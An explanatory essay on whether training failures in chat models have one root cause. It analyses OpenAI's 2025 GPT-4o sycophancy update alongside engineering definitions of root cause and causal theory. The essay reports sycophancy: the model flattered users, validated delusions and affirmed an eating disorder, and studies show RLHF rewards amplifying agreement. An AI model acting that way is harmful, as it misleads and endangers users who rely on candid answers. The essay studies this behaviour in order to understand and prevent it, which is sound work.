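# Do behavior failures caused by training have a single root cause?

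## What does it mean to say that a training failure has a root cause?

A chat model is a computer program that replies to what a user types. Its developer trains it by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it (its parameters) until its output improves, rather than by writing the replies or the rules for producing them. Sometimes a model comes out of training with a habit that nobody at the company wanted, such as flattering users, working the same odd word into every answer, or cheating on tasks. If the public notices, the developer may publish a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and why. Software engineers have long used the term. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a handbook chapter about learning from outages, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident that covers its impact, what engineers did about it, "the root cause(s)" and the follow-up work that should prevent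 a repeat.

When AI developers report on training failures, some name one root cause, some list several causes that interacted, and some say they could not isolate any. Whether training failures have a single root cause depends partly on evidence and partly on what "root cause" means. Engineers and safety agencies use the term in more than one sense, and applying any of these senses to a chat model requires knowing roughly how companies make such models.

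### From raw text to a released model

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, piece by piece. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage fluently, but it makes a poor assistant. The later stages that turn it into a good one are called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes them in detail. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

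OpenAI first uses supervised fine-tuning to train the pretrained model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt and the developer's scoring system rates them. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. This adjustment uses only the score, without the reasons for it.

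That score comes from several sources, and each source is a reward signal. OpenAI lists some of the things it wants its signals to capture: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum,

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n,$$

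where each $r$ is one signal's rating of a response and each $w$ is the weight that the developer gives to that signal. OpenAI discloses neither its formula nor its weights in the post, but it does write that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the behavior that results, and that each signal "has its quirks". Relative weighting matters because a new signal dilutes the old ones even if nobody touches them, and two responses can trade places in the ranking after a change of weights although every individual rating stays the same.

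Companies often repeat post-training. In the year after GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each involving new post-training. Staff often tested many small adjustments to the training process independently, then combined them in one model and evaluated it for launch.

In a post describing its practice in the spring of 2025, OpenAI listed several checks that a candidate model went through before release. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of test material on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, and the blocking ones dealt mostly with the harm a malicious user might do. For its most capable models, OpenAI added tests for severe dangers such as help with biological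 weapons, as well as red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior. Finally, the company ran a small A/B test, in which it gave some real users the new model and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired responses and their usage with those for the old one. OpenAI announced changes to this process in the same post.

### Failures that training puts into the model

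A training-induced behavior failure is an unwanted pattern in a model's behavior caused by how training shaped its parameters. Other things can make a chat product misbehave, and the result may look identical to the user.

A model can misbehave for reasons other than its training. One is an ordinary software bug. Google's second handbook chapter titled *Postmortem Culture* gives an example from outside AI, in which a bug in maintenance automation, combined with weak rate limits, took thousands of servers offline at once during a routine equipment retirement. The chat equivalent might be an app that attaches the wrong conversation to a user's question. Another possible cause is the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to act. If it tells the model to be relentlessly encouraging, the model may gush even if its training had no flaw. The fault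 can also be in the software that runs the model for its users. A model produces probabilities for the next piece of text, and separate code picks one. If that code is wrong, even a sound model can write gibberish.

Engineers can roughly distinguish training failures from failures caused by the system prompt or the surrounding software by swapping parts. If a model flatters users, for example, they can delete the system prompt and run the model on software they trust. If the flattery persists, but disappears when they load the previous version's parameters into the same setup, training caused it. This test can mislead, because a trained habit may appear only under certain prompts, and a new prompt can hide a habit without removing it. A bug in the program that scores responses during reinforcement learning is a borderline case. If the model learns from the wrong scores, the effect is in its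 parameters, and fixing the program doesn't fix the model. This still counts as a training failure, and the developer has to train again or go back to an earlier version.

### Enough alone, first in line, or worth repairing

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the senses of "root cause". A company trains a tutoring chatbot for schoolchildren using a single signal, an accuracy checker with a weight of 1. One team then adds a second signal, also with a weight of 1, based on the smiley buttons pupils press to rate replies. In the same week, another team halves the checker's weight because it finds the checker too harsh on short answers. Suppose a pupil submits a wrong sum, and the chatbot could either correct it or praise it. The checker gives the correction 1 and the praise 0, while the pupils' signal gives the correction 0.2 and the praise 0.8.

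| Weight of checker | Weight of pupils' signal | Score of correcting reply | Score of praising reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (before March) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 (after March) | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With both changes in place the praising reply wins, and the tutor learns to applaud wrong sums.

In everyday speech "the root cause" often means the one factor that was enough by itself, with everything else as it normally was. Call this the sufficiency sense. Safety agencies come close to it mainly when they define contributing causes. An older text for inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes these as causes that "by themselves would not create the problem". *Causal Analysis* (2024), a US Department of Energy (DOE) standard, similarly says that a contributing cause raises the likelihood of an incident together with other causes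 but "individually did not cause the incident". A reader could infer that a root cause would be enough alone, but neither agency draws that inference, and both define root causes in terms of repair. The tutor's failure has no root cause in the sufficiency sense, because the two middle rows of the table show what each March change would have done alone, and in both the correcting reply stays ahead.

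"Root cause" can also mean the earliest factor in the causal chain (the origin sense). *What is Root Cause Analysis (RCA)?*, from the American Society for Quality (ASQ), a professional body for quality management, defines a root cause as the highest-level cause, the one that "sets in motion the entire cause-and-effect reaction". An internal procedure at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, implies something similar. It describes contributing causes as those that did not initiate the problem, but without which it could not have happened or would have been milder. French usage makes the idea explicit. The IEC's international standard *Root cause analysis (RCA)* (2015) has the French title *Analyse de cause initiale*, "analysis of the initial cause", and the *Glossary* from Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical publisher, treats "initial cause" and "root cause" as synonyms.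 Its English definition is "an unprecedented causal factor relevant to the analysis", where "unprecedented" is probably a clumsy translation of "with nothing before it".

The words "relevant to the analysis" matter because every cause has earlier causes, and someone has to decide where to stop. NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026) gives one stopping rule. Inspectors who review a plant operator's own investigation check whether the operator kept asking "why?" until the answers were beyond its control. By this rule, a lightning strike may be a cause of an accident but not a root cause, though a failure to plan for lightning could be. In the tutor example, suppose the company had installed the smiley buttons two years earlier to find out which lessons bored people. The pupils' signal would not have existed without the buttons,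 so tracing its causes back leads to a decision that had nothing to do with training. The halving of the checker's weight has a separate origin.

Most of the formal definitions follow a third idea, the repair sense, in which the root cause is the factor whose correction would stop the failure from recurring. The NRC asks for the most basic reason for a failure "which, if corrected, would preclude repetition", and gives four criteria:

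- the problem would not have occurred without the root cause;
- the problem will not recur once someone corrects or eliminates it;
- the correction also prevents similar conditions;
- the operator can realistically make the correction.

DOE also defines a root cause as a factor whose correction would prevent the same or similar incidents, and adds that root causes are higher-order causes that account for whole classes of deficiencies. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines a root cause less strictly, as a flaw in the software or in how people work whose repair gives engineers confidence that the event will not recur "in the same way". This definition requires confidence rather than prevention, and it leaves out the similar incidents that both agencies include.

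In the repair sense, an incident can have several root causes. Google's engineers describe a hypothetical incident caused by a combination of too little automation, software that crashes on bad input and too little testing of a script. They would count each of the three as a root cause, because each needs repair. The NRC also allows for several root causes in complex problems. An independent investigation of problems with Boeing's Starliner spacecraft identified three, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. The first was that NASA had managed Boeing too loosely.

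What counts as the root cause of the tutor's failure depends on how strictly one reads the repair sense. If the company restores the checker's full weight, the correcting reply wins by 1.2 to 0.8. If it drops the pupils' signal instead, the correcting reply wins by 0.5 to 0. Either repair would probably satisfy Google's definition. Neither clearly meets the NRC's third criterion, since another pair of changes could produce a different bad habit next year. An investigator applying that criterion would ask how two teams could alter the same score in the same week without either of them looking at the total, and might conclude that the root cause was that no one was responsible for it.

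Some definitions of "root cause" combine the idea of origin with the idea of repair. In ASQ's definition, a root cause is both the factor that starts the reaction and one that the organization should permanently eliminate. The slides of *Learning From NASA Mishaps* order causes from proximate to intermediate to root, which suggests origin, but they justify tracing causes back to the root on grounds of repair. If investigators stop at the part that failed, the underlying causes remain and can produce similar mishaps.

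### Causes of the behavior and causes of its release

Before the launch, the tutoring company's testers gave the new model a thousand sums and counted how many it solved. It did well. Nobody tested how it would respond to a pupil's wrong sum. In a small trial, the pupils pressed the smiley button more than ever, and the company released the model to every school.

The missing test allowed a flattering tutor to reach users, but it did not cause the flattery, because training had already fixed the model's parameters before testing began. With the test in place, the same training run would have produced the same model, but only the testers would have used it. If the model had been sound, the missing test would have done no harm.

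Manufacturers have long separated the question of why a problem occurred from the question of why it went unnoticed. In the eight disciplines method, or 8D, which is common in the car industry, ASQ's *Eight Disciplines 8D* tells the team to answer both when it looks for root causes. Siemens calls the two lines of inquiry the "occur cause path" and the "escape cause path", and has the team ask a chain of whys along each. Similarly, if a maintenance job leaves a reactor system inoperable and the test afterwards fails to reveal it, the NRC expects the operator to explain the test's failure as well as the maintenance error. OpenAI's sycophancy post has separate headings for what went wrong in training and why the review process did not catch it.

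The separation affects which factors can count as causes. The NRC's first criterion is that the problem would not have occurred without the root cause. The missing test meets this criterion if the problem is that thousands of children received praise for wrong sums, since a good test would have kept the model away from them, but not if the problem is that the tutor gives such praise at all. An investigator therefore has to state the effect before looking for its cause. The repair also depends on the effect. Adding the test protects the pupils, but the trainers could still produce a flattering tutor every few months and have to catch it each time.

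The two kinds of cause can still contribute to each other. Pupils who enjoy the released tutor's praise keep pressing the smiley button. If the company trains the next version on those ratings, a failure in testing one version becomes part of the reason the next version flatters.

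## What did OpenAI blame for GPT-4o's sycophancy?

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night the company changed the system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

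The new version flattered users effusively. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a user who wrote "Oh God, please stop this" after ChatGPT told them they had "just said something deep as hell without flinching". Other replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions, and it connected this behavior to mental health risks and emotional over-reliance.

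According to the newsletter Interconnects, the update changed the model's parameters and not only the system prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, also had sycophancy issues. OpenAI's explanations deal almost entirely with the increase in sycophancy in late April, rather than with why GPT-4o already tended to flatter users.

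### Two explanations in one week

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The only cause it gave was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" when adjusting the model's default personality to feel more intuitive, and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, refine its training techniques and system prompts, and let more users test models before release.

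OpenAI's longer postmortem, published on May 2, gave a different diagnosis. The update had combined several candidate improvements, meant "to better incorporate user feedback, memory, and fresher data, among others". Each had looked beneficial in individual tests, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". The company believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which it didn't identify but said "had been holding sycophancy in check".

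| Change in the update | What OpenAI attributed to it, beyond the combined weakening | OpenAI's qualification |
|---|---|---|
| A new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | It can favor agreeable replies, which amplified the shift | "sometimes", "likely" |
| Memory | It makes sycophancy worse in some cases | No evidence that it broadly increases sycophancy |
| Fresher data | Nothing | None |
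| Other changes, unnamed | Nothing | None |

OpenAI gave its three causes as examples from a longer list, though people often describe the failure as having only three.

Only the first row shows a mechanism that leads directly to flattery. The new signal raised the scores of replies that users liked. Users sometimes like agreement, so training made agreeable replies more likely. OpenAI also defended the signal, saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

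It is less clear whether memory's contribution came from training. ChatGPT's memory feature lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations, so memory can affect a reply regardless of how the model was trained. OpenAI didn't explain whether it meant this effect or a change in how it trained the model to use memories. Later research makes the first effect plausible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit undue agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a persona also raised it, even when the persona belonged to somebody else, while long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly. This doesn't establish that memory mattered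 in April 2025, but it was reasonable for OpenAI to suspect that it did "in some cases".

OpenAI did not explain how fresher data could weaken a reward signal. New training examples do not add a competing reward. They might have changed the mix of prompts on which the reward signals were used, but that is a guess.

### Why the update reached users

OpenAI was much more definite about why it had not caught the problem. Its offline evaluations, including those that tested behavior, "generally looked good", and the small group of users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI was researching related issues, such as models that mirror their users and users who come to rely on models emotionally, but that work had not become part of the release process. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages it.

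Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the numbers were favorable, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

OpenAI also wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, since some of them were more concerned about tone and style. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, gave a somewhat different account. Its article, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, gives the candidate's internal name as HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations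 going and to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The two accounts can both be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test finding. Even so, the Times's version makes it look more as if OpenAI overrode a specific warning than overlooked the problem. It also suggests that the A/B test favored the sycophantic version, since a test that counts return visits will do so if people return more often to a model that validates them.

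On May 2, OpenAI said it would let behavior problems block a launch, add an opt-in "alpha" phase for volunteer users, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, check adherence to the Model Spec more thoroughly, and communicate better about updates. These six improvements concern testing, approval or communication, and none concerns the weight of the thumbs signal or how OpenAI combines changes before training.

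### Several joint causes, or one strong one?

OpenAI's phrases "when combined" and "in aggregate" suggest that several causes acted together, but nearly all the specifics in its two explanations concern user feedback. OpenAI named no other cause in its April 29 post, and in its May 2 post it used feedback as its example of the combination.

Many outside readers blamed user feedback. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) reported that the problem "seemed to stem from" the thumbs buttons. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that adding signals can upset a balance that had been preventing a problem, but he called user ratings a known cause of sycophancy and complained that OpenAI had not promised to stop training on them. He quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky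 because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. He also quotes the technology entrepreneur Emmett Shear, who predicted that OpenAI's use of user feedback in training would inevitably cause more failures of this kind. Shear thought that a model that cheats on a mathematics signal produces bad mathematics, but a model trained on user metrics will learn to manipulate users.

Lowe and Mowshowitz both understood OpenAI to mean that it was using thumbs data as a reward for the first time. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, read it the same way and was surprised, because the company had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. But in its April 29 post, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as something it ordinarily uses to teach its models. Perhaps the ratings had already entered training by another route, and the update made them a separate reward signal.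 If so, the update changed how strongly or how directly they affected the model.

OpenAI could have tested these readings by retraining the model without the thumbs signal, or with the thumbs signal and none of the other changes, but it reported no such runs. Its statement that each change had looked beneficial individually doesn't settle which reading is right, because OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and the separate tests may never have measured it. The thumbs signal alone could have made the model sycophantic and still have looked like an improvement. Mowshowitz, though confident about the role of user feedback, conceded that outsiders know less about how the sycophancy got into the model than about why OpenAI released it.

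At most, OpenAI's account shows that one change plausibly pushed GPT-4o toward flattery and an unknown number of others may have reduced its resistance to flattery.

### Is training on approval enough by itself?

The idea that human approval leads to sycophancy is older than the GPT-4o update. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they examined. They also found that people often prefer well-written sycophantic responses, and that a response matching the user's beliefs is more likely to be preferred even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

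Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference changes a model's behavior. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually starts with people comparing pairs of responses. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer, and uses its predictions as the reward signal. In an idealized version of this training, the odds that the model flatters a user rather than answering candidly become

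$$\frac{\pi(\text{flatter})}{\pi(\text{candid})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{flatter})}{\pi_0(\text{candid})} \times e^{\beta\,(r_{\text{flatter}} - r_{\text{candid}})},$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities before reinforcement learning, $r$ is the reward for each response, and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes. If the reward model scores the flattering response higher, training raises the odds of flattery. If it scores the candid one higher, the same training lowers them.

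To find out which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to a previous answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. So a learned preference signal can be enough to increase sycophancy, though it reduced sycophancy on most of these prompts.

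They also conjectured, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the response, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to reward agreement with it. With ChatGPT's thumbs buttons, users rate responses to their own prompts.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for a bias toward agreeable responses in three public collections of human preferences. They used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user, after checking that its verdicts matched the human majority on 275 of 299 examples. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful response, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models,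 and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries. In all three, the two responses most often tied on agreement.

The researchers conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. Their more detailed breakdown is less reassuring for a company that trains on its users' ratings. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from ordinary users, is the closest of the three datasets to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

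Other researchers have questioned whether sycophancy begins in preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Their three benchmarks measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, and how often it validates users who ask for personal advice or avoids being direct with them. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points, between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of preference training.

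| Model | Abandons correct answers | Sides with opinions | Validates in personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −5.4 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +3.3 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −5.8 | +7.2 | −0.8 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In every comparison, the supervised model had already reached at least 92 percent of the preference-trained model's score. The third column is closest to what GPT-4o did, and its scores were already between 74 and 84 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

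Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and may not represent larger ones. Much of the supervised training data also came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so human approval may have influenced the small models indirectly. This weakens the case against blaming human preferences more directly than model size does.

Such studies disagree partly because they count different behaviors as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, even models straight out of pretraining shifted toward B, and they shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When the objection came after the model had answered,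 the pretrained models largely kept their answers, while every version with post-training gave way more often than its pretrained ancestor. Deferring to a claim made before the question therefore comes from pretraining, and giving way to a later objection comes from post-training. The experiment didn't measure a third behavior, praising a user's half-formed idea, which is what GPT-4o did.

OpenAI's remark about a signal that held sycophancy in check makes more sense if a model already leans toward flattery before reinforcement learning starts. Suppose a model starts out giving the flattering response four times as often as the candid one, and the candid response earns 2 points more total reward. With $\beta = 1$, the formula above gives a model that flatters 35 percent of the time. If other changes dilute the reward so that the candid response leads by only 1 point, the model flatters 60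 percent of the time, although the reward still favors candor and no signal rewards flattery. In that case, the thumbs signal need not have been the decisive change, or even a necessary one.

Experiments have also produced sycophancy without any approval data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3.2 3B on scores from an automated judge. When the judge's instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than when the instructions downplayed those values. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions. In Yang and colleagues' study, OLMo 3's largest single rise on the opinion benchmark, 11.7 points, came after preference training had ended, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

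*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes another such route. Models trained to sound warmer made more mistakes, and the increase was greater when the user had stated a false belief. In its first post, OpenAI described the update as an attempt to improve GPT-4o's default personality. Training for a friendlier tone could have been among the unnamed "others" on its May 2 list, but OpenAI didn't say in either post whether it had done this.

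## Can several causes be enough together when none of them was needed?

OpenAI wrote that several changes had together tipped GPT-4o toward sycophancy, but it did not explain how they combined. The shift may have required all of the changes, any few of them may have been enough, or one strong change may have caused nearly all of it. Each possibility calls for a different fix and gives a different answer to whether the failure had a root cause.

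A needed cause is a factor without which the failure would not have happened if everything else had stayed the same. Lawyers look for one by asking whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the factor. The tutoring chatbot that learned to praise wrong sums had two needed causes, since undoing either of the March changes would have prevented the failure. A sufficient set is a group of factors that together are enough to produce the failure in the circumstances, and it is minimal if removing any one factor would leave the rest insufficient. Redundant causes are factors that together are more than enough, so that removing any single one would not have prevented the failure.

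### Eight versions of one update

Suppose a company's primary reward signal holds flattery back with a strength of 1.0. The company combines three training changes, A, B and C, in one update, and each pushes the model toward flattery. The model flatters when the pushes add up to more than 1.0. Each change can be included or left out, so there are eight possible versions of the update. For four sets of push sizes, the table shows the total push in each version and whether the model flatters.

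| Changes in the update | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.6 | 1.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, no | 0, no | 0, no | 0, no |
| A | 0.4, no | 0.6, no | 1.1, yes | 0.7, no |
| B | 0.4, no | 0.6, no | 0.1, no | 0.4, no |
| C | 0.4, no | 0.6, no | 0.1, no | 0.2, no |
| A and B | 0.8, no | 1.2, yes | 1.2, yes | 1.1, yes |
| A and C | 0.8, no | 1.2, yes | 1.2, yes | 0.9, no |
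| B and C | 0.8, no | 1.2, yes | 0.2, no | 0.6, no |
| A, B and C | 1.2, yes | 1.8, yes | 1.3, yes | 1.3, yes |

The model flatters after the full update in every column. With pushes of 0.4 each, it flatters only after the full update, so A, B and C are all needed and none is enough alone. With pushes of 0.6 each, any two changes form a minimal sufficient set. The model would still have flattered if any one change had been left out, so none of them is needed. With 1.1, 0.1 and 0.1, A is both needed and enough, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear "root cause". With 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, A and B are needed and C is idle. C pushes toward flattery, but adding or removing it doesn't change the outcome in any row.

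The numbers are invented, and real pushes may not add up this way, because one change can alter the effect of another. The rest of the argument depends only on which versions flatter, so it applies to any mechanism in which the same versions flatter.

A team that tests each change alone before launch will find no flattery in three of the four columns. Removing changes one at a time after the failure can also mislead. In the 0.4 case, an engineer who removes A sees the flattery stop and may report A as the root cause, but a colleague who removes B has equally good evidence for B. In the 0.6 case, the flattery continues whichever single change is removed, so none of the three looks like the cause. All three changes therefore meet the NRC's but-for criterion for a root cause in the 0.4 case and none does in the 0.6 case, although the same three teams contributed equally in both.

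### Shares that add up to 300 percent, or to nothing

The company's managers may still want to know how much each change contributed. An obvious measure is how much of the failure would have gone away if the company had removed that change and kept the others. Because the model either flatters or doesn't, each change's share is either 100 percent or 0.

| Pushes of A, B and C | Share prevented by removing only A, only B, only C | Sum of shares | Equal-credit division (Shapley values) | Smallest repair |
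|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.4 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 300% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Remove any one |
| 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.6 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Remove any two |
| 1.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 1, 0, 0 | Remove A |
| 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 100%, 100%, 0% | 200% | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Remove A or B |

The sums are correct. In the 0.4 case, each change accounts for the whole failure, so the sum counts it three times.

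Epidemiologists have long known that the shares of disease due to different causes can add up to more than 100 percent. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates this with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Each year, there is 1 case per 100,000 people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 per 100,000 who only smoke, 3 per 100,000 who only drink and 12 per 100,000 who do both. If the differences are causal, smokers who drink would have had 3 cases instead of 12 had they not smoked, so smoking accounts for 75 percent of their cases. By the same reasoning, drinking accounts for 67 percent. The two shares add up to 142 percent because many of the cases needed both habits.

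The shares of cases attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100 percent, because one case can have several causes. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 percent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that less than 40 percent was left. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious because it assumes that each cancer has only one cause, and they conclude that the sum of such shares has no upper limit. It would be the same mistake to argue that memory can't have mattered much to a model's flattery because user feedback explains most of it.

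Some methods force the total to 100 percent. The best known is Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in game theory to divide the proceeds of cooperation fairly. Applied here, the method adds the changes one by one in each of the six possible orders and credits whichever change takes the sum past 1.0. In the 0.4 case, the last change always gets the credit, and each change comes last in two of the six orders. In the 0.6 case, the middle change always gets the credit, and each change comes in the middle twice. Every change therefore scores one third in both cases.

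Attributing one third of the failure to each change doesn't help the company repair it, though it would be a reasonable way for the three teams to split a bill. The shares are the same whether reverting any one change fixes the failure or the failure persists whichever one is reverted. They also don't show how strong the primary signal would have to be to hold back all three changes, which is 1.2 in the 0.4 case and 1.8 in the 0.6 case.

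Another method assigns weights to combinations of causes instead of single causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* describes weights for classes of "causal pies", which are sets of causes that are enough to produce the disease, and these weights sum to 100 percent. In the 0.4 case the only such set is A, B and C together, so it would presumably receive all the weight, which would not have to be divided among the three causes.

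### Causes as parts of a sufficient set

The but-for test seems flawed if it finds no cause in the 0.6 case, since something caused the flattery. Philosophers, lawyers and epidemiologists have each addressed this problem by defining a cause as part of a set of conditions that together are sufficient for the effect.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, discusses a house fire that experts say was caused by a short circuit. Mackie argues they mean that the short circuit was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the fire. The short circuit was insufficient by itself, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler in the right place. Neither the short circuit nor the whole set was necessary for the fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started it instead. Mackie calls such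 a part an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

To claim that A caused a particular event is, on Mackie's account, usually to claim four things:

- A is at least an INUS condition of the event, which allows for the simpler cases where A is enough alone or is always necessary;
- A was present;
- the other members of its sufficient set were present;
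- no sufficient set without A was present.

All four claims hold for A, B and C in the 0.4 case, for A in the 1.1 case, and for A and B in the 0.7 case, where C belongs to no minimal sufficient set. In the 0.6 case, the last claim fails. B and C were both present and were enough without A, so A did not cause the flattery. By the same argument, neither did B or C.

Mackie knew about this difficulty. In his examples, lightning and a tramp's cigarette end set fire to a barn at the same moment, and two bullets pass through a man's heart simultaneously. He replies that ordinary speakers also hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, and that anyone who wants to can add a rule that counts both as causes. This fairly describes how people talk, but it doesn't help an investigator decide which training changes to record.

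Mackie's idea of a causal field is more useful to an investigator. When people ask for a cause, they are asking what separates cases with the effect from cases without it within some range, usually unstated, called the field. A dose of radiation may explain why a man has skin cancer now and didn't before, but not why he has it when other men who received the same dose do not. In the example, a company that compares the new model with the old one, trained with the same primary signal, will blame some of A, B and C. A company that compares it with a rival's model, trained with the same three changes and a much stronger primary signal, will blame the weak signal. OpenAI's comparison of late April with March could not reveal whatever made GPT-4o lean toward flattery in both months.

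Rothman and Greenland illustrate the same dependence with chickens. One strain develops yellow legs when it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow legs in only one and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some birds white corn, concludes that the trait comes from diet. Both genes and corn are necessary, and each farmer notices the one that varies on their farm.

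The standard legal test for redundant causes is NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Richard Wright proposed it for the law of civil wrongs in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, he was building on Mackie and on a nearly identical test by the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A factor passes if it belonged to a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the outcome, and that would not have been sufficient without it. Unlike Mackie's fourth claim, the test allows other sufficient sets to have been present too.

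Study notes on adambrown.info summarize Wright's example of seven polluters. Each discharges one unit of waste, and five units are enough to do the damage. Removing any one unit would not have prevented the damage, and one unit alone would have been harmless. Yet each unit is a necessary part of a sufficient set made up of it and four others. The 0.6 case has the same structure. A and B are enough together, but B alone is not, so A is a cause. The same reasoning makes B and C causes. The test still excludes the idle C in the 0.7 case, because every sufficient set that includes C would be enough without it.

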